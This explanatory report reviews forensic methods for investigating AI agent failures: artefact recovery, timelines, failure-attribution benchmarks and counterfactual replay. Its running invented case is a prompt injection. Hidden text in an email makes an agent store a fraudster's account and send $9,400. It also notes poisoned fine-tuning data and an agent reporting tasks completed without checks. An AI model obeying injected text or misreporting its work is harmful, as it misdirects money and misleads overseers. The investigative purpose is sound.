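Established guidance already covers evidence that disappears or belongs to someone else. NIST notes that getting an internet provider's records typically requires a court order, and advises analysts to look for another source of the same data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept these foundations but criticize the guidance for not describing prompts, model weights, retrieved documents or tool-call traces in any detail.

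The bigger problem is that an examiner can normally recheck a finding on a preserved disk, but not on a rented model that the provider has since changed or retired. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that would tie a particular behaviour to the exact model version, configuration, retrieved data and serving conditions. Without it, an outsider who tests the model in November cannot be sure it is the same one that acted in September.

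An agent can also leave different traces for the same request, contrary to what examiners expect. In Gruber and Hilgert's experiments, a request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file of periodic tasks. An examiner who knew only about scheduled jobs would have missed the reminders stored in the file. ISO/IEC's repeatability requirement can still apply to the examination, since reading a saved log twice should give the same answer even if running the agent twice does not.

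### What the OpenClaw study could and could not recover

The study Gruber and Hilgert released in April 2026 is a good guide to what an agent leaves on a disk. They first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data, then installed it on a clean virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole disk they could copy at any moment. After each action, such as installing the agent, sending it a text or voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a helper agent, they saved a copy of the disk. They compared each copy with the one before to see which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or modified, and which timestamps had changed. They filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the remaining files against what they had typed.

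They sort the artefacts, the traces that software leaves behind, into five classes:

| Class | Examples in OpenClaw | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text, changes of model | How the model interpreted a request and why it chose a tool, as far as the text is faithful |
| Identity and configuration | Settings and their backups, persona files, skills, credentials | Which model, tools and permissions the agent had, and roughly when they changed |
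| Knowledge and recall | Daily notes, long-term memory, user profile | What information the agent had available |
| Communication | Chat messages, attachments, channel settings | Who asked for what, when and through which app |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs, records of helper agents | What the agent did, and whether a user had just asked for it |

The session transcript is the richest source and contributes to all five classes. With some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the final answer and hides the recorded reasoning and tool details, so an investigator cannot assume that the user knew what the transcript contains. When a session is deleted, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but removes it from the index and adds "deleted" and a timestamp to the file name.

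Each tool call has its own identifier, which also appears in the call's result and in the separate runtime log, so investigators can match these records. If a call is in the log but missing from the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert's software makes this comparison automatically and merges logs, transcripts and configuration changes into one timeline.

Gruber and Hilgert could not recover the exact text the model received at each step, because OpenClaw does not store it permanently and its report on the system prompt sometimes disappears. Investigators can piece together old versions of a memory file from the agent's recorded reads and edits, but those records do not include changes a person made directly in the file. The model's reasoning was also incomplete, because the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted data instead of the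 full text. Even visible reasoning may omit what influenced the answer. They add that even a complete set of inputs would not guarantee a single explanation.

The study did not examine working memory or network traffic, or test how long the traces last. It covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, so the exact file locations may soon be out of date, but the five classes should hold for longer. When Gruber and Hilgert compared the classes with published lists of artefacts from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for connecting agents, and from the ChatGPT mobile app, every AI-specific item fitted into one of them.

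Programs that run a model on the user's own computer also leave evidence on disk. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) looks for past prompts in Ollama's history file, LM Studio's conversation files and, for llama.cpp, the command line's history.

### Full, partial and no access to the model

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process model, published in August 2026, starts by asking what the investigator can reach. The same incident can look quite different to the model provider, the deployer and an outside authority:

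| Access | Who typically has it | What they can collect | What they can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | Model provider | Weights, training data, training settings and server logs | Whether training data, a hidden backdoor or a changed model explains the behaviour |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Deployer | Prompts, logs, document store, memory and tool-call traces | Which text reached the agent, how an injection travelled and how the parts they control behave on a rerun |
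| None ("black-box") | Regulator or outside response team | Outputs, timing and the reported model version | Whether the behaviour recurs in tests of the live model or of an imitation |

In an invented example, an AI financial adviser steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The provider traces the steering to poisoned examples in the data used to fine-tune the model, and reports this with high confidence. The firm that deployed the agent finds that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that its policy checks ran as configured, and reports medium confidence. The regulator can show a harmful pattern using an imitation of the model, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or its input, so its confidence is low.

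The provider's "high confidence" looks overstated. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe methods for tracing behaviour to training data as often approximate and hard for others to reproduce, and they have not tested their own process on a collection of real investigations. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, are more sceptical about examining the model. They matched the questions investigators ask with the available artefacts and judged that existing techniques can establish what an AI system did, but that new ones are needed to link an action to the input that led to it or to answer questions about a model's purpose and capabilities. They recommend beginning with ordinary documents such as policies, test results, audits and version histories, and examining the model only as a last resort.

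This advice suits the purchasing case, where the company can find the waiver below $10,000 in its settings and perhaps in a manager's email. It also has a precedent in the official investigation of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. When Staeves and colleagues applied their catalogue to that investigation, more than half of the 30 AI-related items were governance records, including hiring standards and a fatigue policy.

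An investigator with no access to the model can still ask for usage and billing records, which Staeves and colleagues note may be the only evidence available. These records might confirm that the reader agent made a model call just after the email arrived, but would not contain the email's text. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give outsiders more than this by setting up secure programmes in which investigators can examine a model on site or through a special interface.

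### Joining timelines from several organisations

An investigator building a joint timeline needs events that appear in more than one organisation's records. In the invented case, the deployer's clock shows local time, two hours ahead of UTC, and runs 40 seconds fast:

| Record holder | Event | Time in the record | Corrected time (UTC) | Link to other records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email vendor | Email arrives | 08:58:04 UTC | 08:58:04 | Message ID |
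| Deployer | Reader agent opens the email | 11:01:20 local | 09:00:40 | Message ID |
| Model provider | Model call containing the email | 09:00:43 UTC | 09:00:43 | Request ID |
| Deployer | Reader agent writes the new account to memory | 11:01:32 local | 09:00:52 | Account number |
| Deployer | Payer agent sends the transfer request | 11:04:10 local | 09:03:30 | Payment reference |
| Bank | Transfer request arrives | 09:03:30 UTC | 09:03:30 | Payment reference |

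The investigator discovers the 40-second clock error by matching the payment reference in the two logs. The same request was sent at 11:04:10 according to one log and received at 09:03:30 according to the other. Two hours of the difference come from the time zone. If the investigator corrected only for that, the bank would seem to have received the request 40 seconds before the payer agent sent it. The investigator can make a second comparison using the model provider's request ID to check whether the clock error stayed the same. The timeline should keep the original times alongside the corrected ones so that others can check the arithmetic.

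Time-zone labels can also be wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a September 2026 session with the model Claude Fable 5 in which the transcript used UTC, but an accompanying file labelled the same clock times as US Eastern, a four-hour error. When timestamps leave the order of events in doubt, investigators can use the dependencies between events to help settle it. For example, a tool cannot return a result before it is called, and the payer agent cannot read the false account number before it is in memory.

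Closeness in time is a poor substitute for a shared identifier when linking sessions. Khan and K S traced files that one coding session wrote and another later read, and found 24 pairs of linked sessions. A simple rule that joined sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of those pairs. The median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. They matched file locations, not contents, so some links could be false if a file changed in between, but the long gaps matter for any system with memory. If the supplier's next invoice had arrived a week later, the email and the payment would have been a week apart.

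Credentials can also link the transfer to a particular piece of software. The bank's log shows which key authorised the transfer, and the deployer's configuration shows which software held that key. These records would also match if someone else had used a shared or stolen key, so the investigator also needs the harness's record of the request.

The volume of material can be a problem. SANS expects a prepared team to turn tens of thousands of artefacts into one coherent timeline within days, writing small analysis tools during the incident if necessary.

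### Common errors in reading the records

Investigators should not treat an agent's own summary, such as the coordinating agent's report of success, as the record of what happened. Khan and K S looked at 322 to-do items that a coding agent had marked as completed after editing files. For 186 of them (58%), the agent had run no check between editing the files and marking the item as completed. The work may still have been correct, and the figures come from one developer using one product. Even so, an investigator should enter "completed" in the timeline as a claim and look for other evidence of the result.

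Relying on a single log causes similar errors, because a log of requests does not show which ones succeeded. Of the 3,548 file changes that the agent in Khan and K S's study requested, 40 never succeeded. For the $9,400 payment, investigators have to match the payer agent's request with the bank's confirmation. Labels can also mislead investigators, since a helper agent's transcript in OpenClaw may label a message from the main agent as coming from the "user". An investigator who read only that transcript could hold a person responsible for an instruction that no person gave.

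The third mistake is to read missing entries as proof that nothing happened. The activity may have taken place outside the recorded channels, or the record may have expired. Ezell and colleagues give the example of browser snapshots that do not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Storage limits can also remove much of a record. In Khan and K S's collection, only six of 45 transcripts were larger than two megabytes, but a tool that reloaded at most two megabytes of each would have lost 48% of the data. Evidence can also seem not to exist because researchers did not look for it, which is partly why the published study of AutoGen listed no reasoning traces.

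Before concluding that nobody confirmed the $9,400 payment, an investigator should check that the system normally records confirmations, that the recorder was working that morning and that the entries have not expired. Confirmations of larger payments from the same hour would be good evidence of all three. If there are none, the investigator should mark the confirmation as "unknown" in the timeline.

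## Finding the agent and the step where the failure began

A full trace of the $9,400 payment may have dozens of entries, most of which show the system working normally. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step where the failure began. This is slow to do by hand. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that hired experts needed about 31 minutes per trace, with traces averaging 33 steps. Researchers have therefore tried using language models instead. The models identify the right agent more often than the right step, and experts often disagree about which step is right.

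### Two definitions of where a failure began

In both common definitions, a trace is a numbered list of steps, each taken by one agent, and the outcome is either success or failure.

Who&When, the benchmark that introduced the task in May 2025, looks for the earliest error whose correction would have averted the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula:

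i* = the smallest i for which the run succeeds if the agent acts correctly at step i and everything after that unfolds accordingly

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead:

t* = the smallest t for which every possible continuation after step t fails

In both cases, the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Under Who&When's definition, the $9,400 loss began at step 3, when the reader agent wrote the fraudster's account number to the shared memory. Correcting the approval at step 4 or the transfer at step 5 would also have prevented the loss, but those steps came later. Delegating invoices at step 1 and opening email at step 2 were not errors. The point of no return was step 5. After the memory write, the checker agent could still have asked a person, and after the approval, the payer agent could still have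 compared the account with the one on the supplier's last invoice. After the transfer, only the bank could help. An investigator would therefore name the reader agent under Who&When's definition and the payer agent if looking for the point of no return.

Applying the definitions takes more judgment than the formulas suggest. Someone who thinks the coordinating agent should have ordered a check of every changed account could say that the first error was at step 1. Chen and colleagues also attribute the failure to a later agent's step if that agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, such as a verifier that overlooks a fact another agent made up. If the checker agent was supposed to catch changed bank details, this rule points to step 4, although by the formula the payer agent could still have prevented the loss. Investigators can't determine from the trace whether that was the checker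 agent's job, because the deployer had waived checks below $10,000.

Investigators can use both answers, because the false information got in at step 3 and step 5 was the last chance to stop it. When they name a step in a report, they should state which definition they are using.

### Three basic methods and their accuracy

Who&When contains 184 failed runs in which experts labelled the responsible agent and step. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents with fixed roles, and 126 from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task. The tasks are questions for a general assistant that require several steps, such as searching the web and combining the results. Researchers tried three ways of having a model find the error:

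- Whole log at once: the model reads the entire trace and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the trace from the beginning, one more step at a time, and stops when it decides that the latest step contains the error.
- Halving: the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The methods differ in how much text the model reads because it may read the same text repeatedly. For a trace with 32 steps of equal length, the model reads 32 steps' worth of text with the whole-log method. With halving, it reads 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 62 if each call contains only the remaining part. With the step-by-step method, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 if each call repeats everything so far and the error is at the end.

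Liao and colleagues give these accuracies for the case where the model does not know the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

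The whole-log method identified the agent most accurately and cost the least. None of the methods was very good at finding the step. On the Magentic-One traces they found it in three or four of 58 cases, and on the CaptainAgent traces they did worse than random choice. These results come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o. The 2026 methods do better, partly because they give the model more of the record and partly because they organise how it searches.

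### What complete traces add

Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer could not reliably find the error from these logs in at least 21% of cases. They collected 220 traces of failed runs from the same two systems and a coding agent, and recorded the full input to every model call, the agents' instructions, and the design of the system.

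GPT-4o named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30% when it had simple tools for looking through these traces and was given the correct answer to each task. Without the inputs and the system description, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19%, so the inputs mattered more than the description. The paper's headline gain of 76% is the relative increase in step accuracy from 17% to 30%.

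In the purchasing case, a log of outputs would show the reader agent recording a new bank account but not the email that led it to do so. The error could then look like a misread invoice.

Chen and colleagues also let the model test its hypotheses about the failure by rerunning part of the task with a changed input, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They observed only the three steps after each change, which can show that the agent's behaviour improved but not that the task would have succeeded.

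Early errors were much harder to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One. Step accuracy was 8% when the error was in the first third of the trace, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An early mistake, such as dividing up the task badly or storing false bank details, may have no visible effect until much later.

### Following an error through the trace

A failed run usually contains several steps that look wrong, some of which only pass on an earlier mistake. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, tries to separate the origin from the steps that inherit it:

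1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. It maps which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It follows these links backwards from the visible failure, then works forwards again and marks where an agent introduced, passed on, changed or corrected a piece of wrong information. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that does not work.
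4. It selects up to two suspects from the chain of information and two from the loops.
5. It has a model judge which correction would have prevented the failure.

For the $9,400 payment, EMFA would start at the transfer and trace the account number back through the shared memory to the point where the reader agent wrote it. The checker and payer agents only passed the number on, so EMFA should identify step 3 as the step where the failure began.

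Without being given the correct answer, EMFA found the right step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One traces in Who&When and 50.0% of the CaptainAgent traces. The best earlier method, CHIEF, scored 29.3% and 45.6%. EMFA did much better than the three basic methods, but its lead over CHIEF on the Magentic-One traces, 19 correct against 17, is too small to show that it is better. With three newer open-weight models in place of GPT-4o, EMFA's step accuracy on the CaptainAgent traces was only about 40%, perhaps because the researchers had developed their prompts with GPT-4o.

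### Modelling agents and steps together

Whether a step is wrong can depend on which agent took it. Changing a supplier's bank details is normal for an agent that maintains supplier records but suspicious for one that reads email. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a small neural network. The network represents each step by its text and the steps before and after it, builds a profile of each agent from the steps that agent took, and uses that profile to update its representations of those steps. It then estimates a probability of fault for every agent and every step.

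ASCon did well on data similar to its training data. On 790 test traces from a collection called TracerTraj, it identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%, compared with 75.2% and 52.7% for the best earlier method. On Who&When, without further training, its accuracy was only 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps. A company investigating its own system would also have to use ASCon without further training, unless it has a large set of labelled failures from that system.

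The network was more useful as an aid to a larger model. On its own, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 22.3% of Who&When's traces and named the right agent in 58.7%. When Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's probabilities to its input, those figures rose to 43.5% and 67.4%.

### Searching long records

The CaptainAgent traces in Who&When have a median length of about 2,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a model can easily read a whole trace. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents MegaRCA-Mix, a harder set of 50 failed runs. Its records include settings, logs and files as well as the trace, and their median length is 286,000 tokens. The task also differs somewhat, because the investigating model has to classify the first error that mattered by the kind of fault and the part of the system responsible, which may be the agent's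 model, the harness, the environment or the program that graded the result.

Raj and colleagues found that models tend to settle on a plausible explanation before they have read enough. In their method, Continual Search, the model gives a first answer and then, over three more turns, has to challenge that answer and look for evidence it has not yet examined. As a control, they asked the model only to reconsider. They measured the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false and missed findings:

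| Model, on MegaRCA-Mix | First answer | After reconsidering | After Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

Searching for new evidence clearly helped Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.5 gained just as much from being asked to reconsider as from searching. On TRAIL, another set of long traces, the method raised Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.482 to 0.543 and the average cost per trace from $1.59 to $3.43. A majority vote over four separate answers from the same model cost $6.52 and scored only 0.430.

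The extra turns made results worse on short traces, where GPT-5.5's score on the CaptainAgent part of Who&When fell from 0.516 to 0.437. A model that has already read the whole trace can abandon a correct answer when pressed to find something new. An investigator should check how much of the trace the model has read before asking it to look again. *SAFARI* (2026) also gives the model tools for searching a trace in segments, which is the only option when the trace is too long for the model to read at once.

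### How far experts agree

All these scores measure agreement with labels that people chose. In Chen and colleagues' study, three experienced developers labelled the traces. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then talked until they were unanimous, so the final labels look more certain than their first judgments were.

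In and colleagues had three experts independently mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 traces from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, and kept their disagreements. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. They disagreed, for example, when one expected the agents to begin with a web search and another thought it reasonable to begin by writing code. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked and weren't asked to find the earliest or decisive one, which probably made them disagree more than Chen and colleagues' developers did.

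In and colleagues score a model against these labels by comparing two rankings of the steps. One ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and the other by how often the model marked them over several attempts. On the Magentic-One traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, while a random ranking scored 0.13. They conclude that models seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

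That is a fair criticism of benchmarks that mark a reasonable second answer as wrong, but it does not show that the models found the causes. Three experts reading the same log can make the same mistake about what the agents would have done next.

### What reruns show about the labels

Who&When's labels assume that the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at the labeled step. The experts judged this by reading the traces and did not rerun them. EMFA's final check is also a judgment, made by a model, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge.

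Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels by restarting agents. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restored the machine to its state after various steps, and let the agent continue from each of those points many times. The fraction of continuations that succeeded estimates V, the agent's chance of success after that step. A large drop in V from one step to the next shows where success became much less likely. Each step's share of the loss is its drop in V divided by the chance of success at the start.

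With invented numbers for the purchasing system, the calculation looks like this:

| After step | Chance of a correct payment (V) | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delegation | 80% | – |
| 2. Reader agent opens the email | 40% | 50% |
| 3. Reader agent writes to memory | 20% | 25% |
| 4. Checker agent approves | 10% | 12.5% |
| 5. Payer agent sends the money | 0% | 12.5% |

Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each failed run. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Seven of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator with a software background labelled 30 of the runs, and the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten marked steps they tested. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measured chances of success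 raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a step marked by a model gave no benefit.

The study shows that the labels are a poor guide to where a run became hopeless and where to restart it. It does not show that 66% of them were wrong under Who&When's definition. V measures how the agent's prospects change, so a mistake the agent was almost certain to make causes no drop when it happens. If the reader agent always obeyed hidden instructions, V would fall when it opened the email at step 2 and stay level when it wrote to memory at step 3, although correcting step 3 would still have saved the money. Testing whether correcting the labelled steps would have rescued the runs requires changing the labelled step before continuing each run.

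The study covers one kind of task, and the measurement takes a lot of computation, with an average of 331 continuations per run. The evaluation also needs a clear pass or fail result, such as a coding test gives, and many business tasks don't have one.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can get more reliable labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed traces made by replaying a successful run up to a chosen step and then introducing an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset includes only runs in which the error turned success into failure. The TracerTraj traces on which ASCon did so well come from *AgenTracer* (2026), which also planted errors and labeled failures by rerunning them with changes.

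Another option is to use tasks whose outcome a program can check exactly. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses simulated customer-service tasks that count as solved if the final database is correct. The label marks the earliest database change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. This is a testable version of the point of no return, but it works only if the agent made such a change. If the agent failed by leaving something undone, the label marks the point where it gave up.

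Planting an error in a trace can leave clues that reveal its location without any diagnosis of the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 *Who&When Pro* traces from an agent that plays text games. A simple word-counting program that scored each step separately found the planted error in all 311. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error, a side effect of how the error was planted.

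Models trained on these labels learned the side effect. They found 99.7% to 100% of the errors, while GPT-4.1, without such training, found 58.8%. Xu and Gao then added ordinary reasoning text after the error without changing the error. The trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by about four. A tool that would fail on a real incident can therefore still score well on planted errors. This may also partly explain why ASCon did so much worse on Who&When than on TracerTraj, though nobody has tested that.

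An average score can also hide the difference between planted and natural failures. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes the two, a word-based program and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3%. The program found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The natural failures mostly came from different kinds of tasks than the planted ones, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a company choosing a tool for real incidents should ask for the tool's score on natural failures.

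### When a failure has several causes

The single label "Reader agent, step 3" leaves out much of what an investigator needs to know about the $9,400 payment. It omits the approval and the transfer, each of which was another chance to stop the loss. It also omits the waiver and the unguarded shared memory. No method that chooses among steps can identify these, because both were in place before the run began.

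Under Who&When's definition, a failure can also have no decisive step. Suppose two emails had contained the same false account number and the reader agent had written it to memory twice. Correcting either write alone would not have saved the money, so neither counts as decisive. If the later steps don't count as errors, because the agents were following their instructions, then no step in the trace meets the definition.

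*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates five points that a single label merges: the origin of a fault, its activation, the first visible deviation, a later symptom and the final result. In the purchasing case, these could be, in order, the memory write, the payer agent's retrieval of the false number, a transfer request to an unfamiliar account, the false report of success and the unpaid supplier. Recording them separately would help an investigator see which safeguard could have acted at each point.

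Allowing several answers creates a scoring problem, because a tool can gain credit by blaming every agent. Xu and Gao demonstrated this on Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to identify all the faulty agents in a conversation. Always blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only exactly correct sets counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

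*ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids labels by giving credit for a diagnosis if acting on it fixes the failure when the run is repeated. This is a good test of a repair, but the repair may come well after the original mistake. A diagnosis that led to stopping the transfer at step 5 would get credit without explaining how the false account got into memory.

### What an investigator can use attribution for

Investigators can best use these tools to decide what to read first. If a tool flags the memory write, an investigator can start with the reader agent's input and ask the email vendor for the original message, which saves time when the record is long. The investigator still needs to test this lead, preferably by rerunning the incident with that step changed.

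It makes sense to ask several models and keep every step they suggest. In and colleagues found that combining models from different companies raised the ranking score on the Magentic-One traces from 0.44 for the best single model to about 0.50. But in Raj and colleagues' tests on TRAIL, a panel of four models scored 0.431, below the 0.482 that Opus 4.8 achieved alone. The two studies used different datasets and scores, but one likely reason for the panel's weaker result is that it took a majority vote, which discards a correct suggestion if only one model makes it, while a ranked list keeps it.

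The investigator should also run the tool on some payments that went well. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. If the tool finds similar "first mistakes" in payments that went well, its finding in the failed payment is weak evidence of where the failure began.

Attribution is too unreliable to establish the cause, and it does not address responsibility. If the company relied on a tool's output of step 5 to tell its insurer that the payer agent caused the loss, the insurer could use the other definition to name the reader agent instead. Neither answer would explain why the company let a $9,400 payment through without asking anyone.

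## Testing causes by replaying the incident

If an attribution tool flags the memory write in the $9,400 payment, the investigator can use counterfactual replay to test whether it caused the harm. This means running the recorded incident again with one element changed to see whether the harm still occurs. Because the agents may act differently each time, the investigator has to run the original and changed versions many times and compare how often the money goes to the fraudster.

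### How a replay works

For the purchasing system, a replay has six steps:

1. Define the harm so that a program can check for it. Here it is a transfer request to the fraudster's account.
2. Restore the system to a recorded moment before the element to be changed, in this case just before the reader agent opens the email. The investigator can load a saved copy of the system, or start it afresh and feed it the recorded result of each earlier call.
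3. Replace the outside world with stubs, small programs that stand in for the mailbox and the bank. They return the recorded replies and move no money.
4. Run the system many times from there with nothing changed.
5. Change one element and run it the same number of times.
6. Compare the two rates of harm, with an interval that allows for chance.

To measure the email's whole effect, the investigator has to start the replay before the email has affected anything. Suppose the investigator restored the system to its state after the memory write and only then deleted the email from the reader agent's history. The false account number would still be in the shared memory, so the payment would probably still go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against pairing a repaired history with a world that the error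 has already damaged.

Stubs can return only what was recorded. If the checker agent asks the bank for the supplier's old account number in a changed run, the trace contains no reply, because no agent asked for it in the real incident. The investigator then has to write a plausible reply and should disclose in the report that it was not recorded.

The agents must also be free to act after the change. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that search documents for answers, contrasts this with editing a finished trace. Deleting the hidden text from the trace does not show whether a later agent would have passed an error on or recovered from it.

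### Three hundred replays of the payment

Suppose the investigator runs three versions of the incident 100 times each. The counts are invented:

| Version | Harmful runs out of 100 | 95% interval | Drop from the unchanged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 96 | 90.2% to 98.4% | – |
| Without the hidden text | 0 | 0% to 3.7% | 96 points (89 to 98) |
| With the check below $10,000 restored | 12 | 7.0% to 19.8% | 84 points (74 to 90) |

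The intervals for the rates come from Wilson's formula, which also works for rates near 0% or 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 harmful runs, this gives (0.139 ± 0.067)/1.038, or 7.0% to 19.8%. The intervals for the drops combine the limits of the two rates.

When the incident was replayed as recorded, 96 runs were harmful, which suggests that the restored system behaves much like the one that lost the money. If only 30 had been harmful, the investigator could not tell whether the company had been unlucky or the replay was a poor copy of the original system.

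The fall from 96 to 0 is strong evidence that the payment would not have gone to the fraudster without the hidden text. It does not show that the text alone was enough, because the check had also been waived. Removing the text also shortens the email, so a careful investigator would add a version with harmless text of the same length in its place.

The count of 12 harmful runs with the check restored depends on an assumption about how the clerk would respond to a confirmation request. If the replay assumes that anyone who receives a request phones the supplier and stops the payment, the 12 losses are runs in which the checker agent approved the payment without asking. If the real clerk would have phoned only half the time and otherwise clicked "yes", half of the other 88 runs would also have ended in a loss, for a total of 56. The investigator can measure how often the agent asks but needs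 other evidence for what the clerk would have done.

The two drops add up to 180 points, more than the 96 points of harm there were to remove, because each change would have prevented most of the losses by itself. The drops therefore can't be treated as shares of the blame.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe other useful changes. The investigator could keep the claim about the new bank account but change its source, for example from "email" to "verified supplier record", to see how much the source affects the agents. In one experiment they cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a wrong claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory rather than their own reasoning. The investigator could also insert the hidden text into a payment that went well, to test whether it misdirects other payments too.

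A cheaper test covers a single decision. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, measures how much a passage X raises the probability of the agent's next action Y:

Δ = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

C is everything in the agent's context. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated prompt injections, the user's request lost most of its influence to the injected passage when an attack succeeded. For the reader agent, Y would be writing the new account to memory. A high Δ would point to the passage worth testing in full replays, but it would not show whether the money would have been sent.

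### Redrawing each decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a program that looks for the decisive step without needing to know the correct action. It keeps everything before a given step as recorded, has the same model make that step's decision again, and lets the run continue. After repeating this many times for each step, it reports how much the rate of harm fell, with uncertainty intervals. By contrast, *AgenTracer* replaces the agent's action with guidance from an oracle that supplies the right action. Shah's program can also force a chosen action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

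When a replay resamples one decision, it also resamples every later one. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem to matter, because rerunning from there gives the decisive step another chance to go right. To correct for this, Shah proposes choosing the latest step at which a new decision still lowers the rate of harm by more than chance would explain, which is a statistical version of the point of no return.

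Shah tested the program on two small artificial models with known answers. In one, which had three steps, only the middle step decided the outcome. The program found that step and measured no significant effect after it. This result confirms that the method works as designed on a simple case, but it is little evidence of how often the method would find the cause of a real incident. Shah also used stand-ins instead of real tools with side effects.

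The method would reveal little about the $9,400 payment. When the incident was replayed as recorded, every agent from the reader onwards already made a new decision, and 96 runs still ended in harm, a drop of only four points. The model obeys the hidden text so reliably that its decision looks like a fixed part of the situation, so the investigator has to change the email instead.

### Telling a repair from a lucky rerun

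Many replay methods correct a suspected step and check whether the task then succeeds. The agents might have succeeded on a second try even without the correction, so a success does not prove that the correction caused it.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often failures recur when a run is repeated. Their program, SymTrace, restarts the agent system and checks each request to a model or tool against the recorded one. If they match, it returns the recorded result; if not, the replay stops. At a chosen step, it lets the agents continue live. On 536 failed runs of web tasks, rerunning the whole task reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, compared with 81% for SymTrace. The failure recurred in all three attempts for 41% of runs with full reruns and 52% with SymTrace. The model ran at temperature zero, which is meant to remove random choice, so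 investigators cannot assume that this setting makes a rerun repeatable.

Of the methods that reran the whole task, the best repaired 6.9% of the failures within three attempts. Changing one suspicious step and continuing from there repaired 20% in a single attempt. This suggests that the targeted changes did more than give the agents another chance, but Luan and colleagues did not run a control that restarted from the same step without changing it.

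*ReplayRCA* compares each proposed correction with a control, which restarts the run at the same step with the agent's original action. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any correction. They then asked 13 models to repair 62 failures in a simulated back office by changing one action. Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, raising the success rate 51 percentage points above the control (interval 40 to 63), but no model was reliably better than any other. One correction by Gemini 3.8 Flash reduced the successes from three out of five to none.

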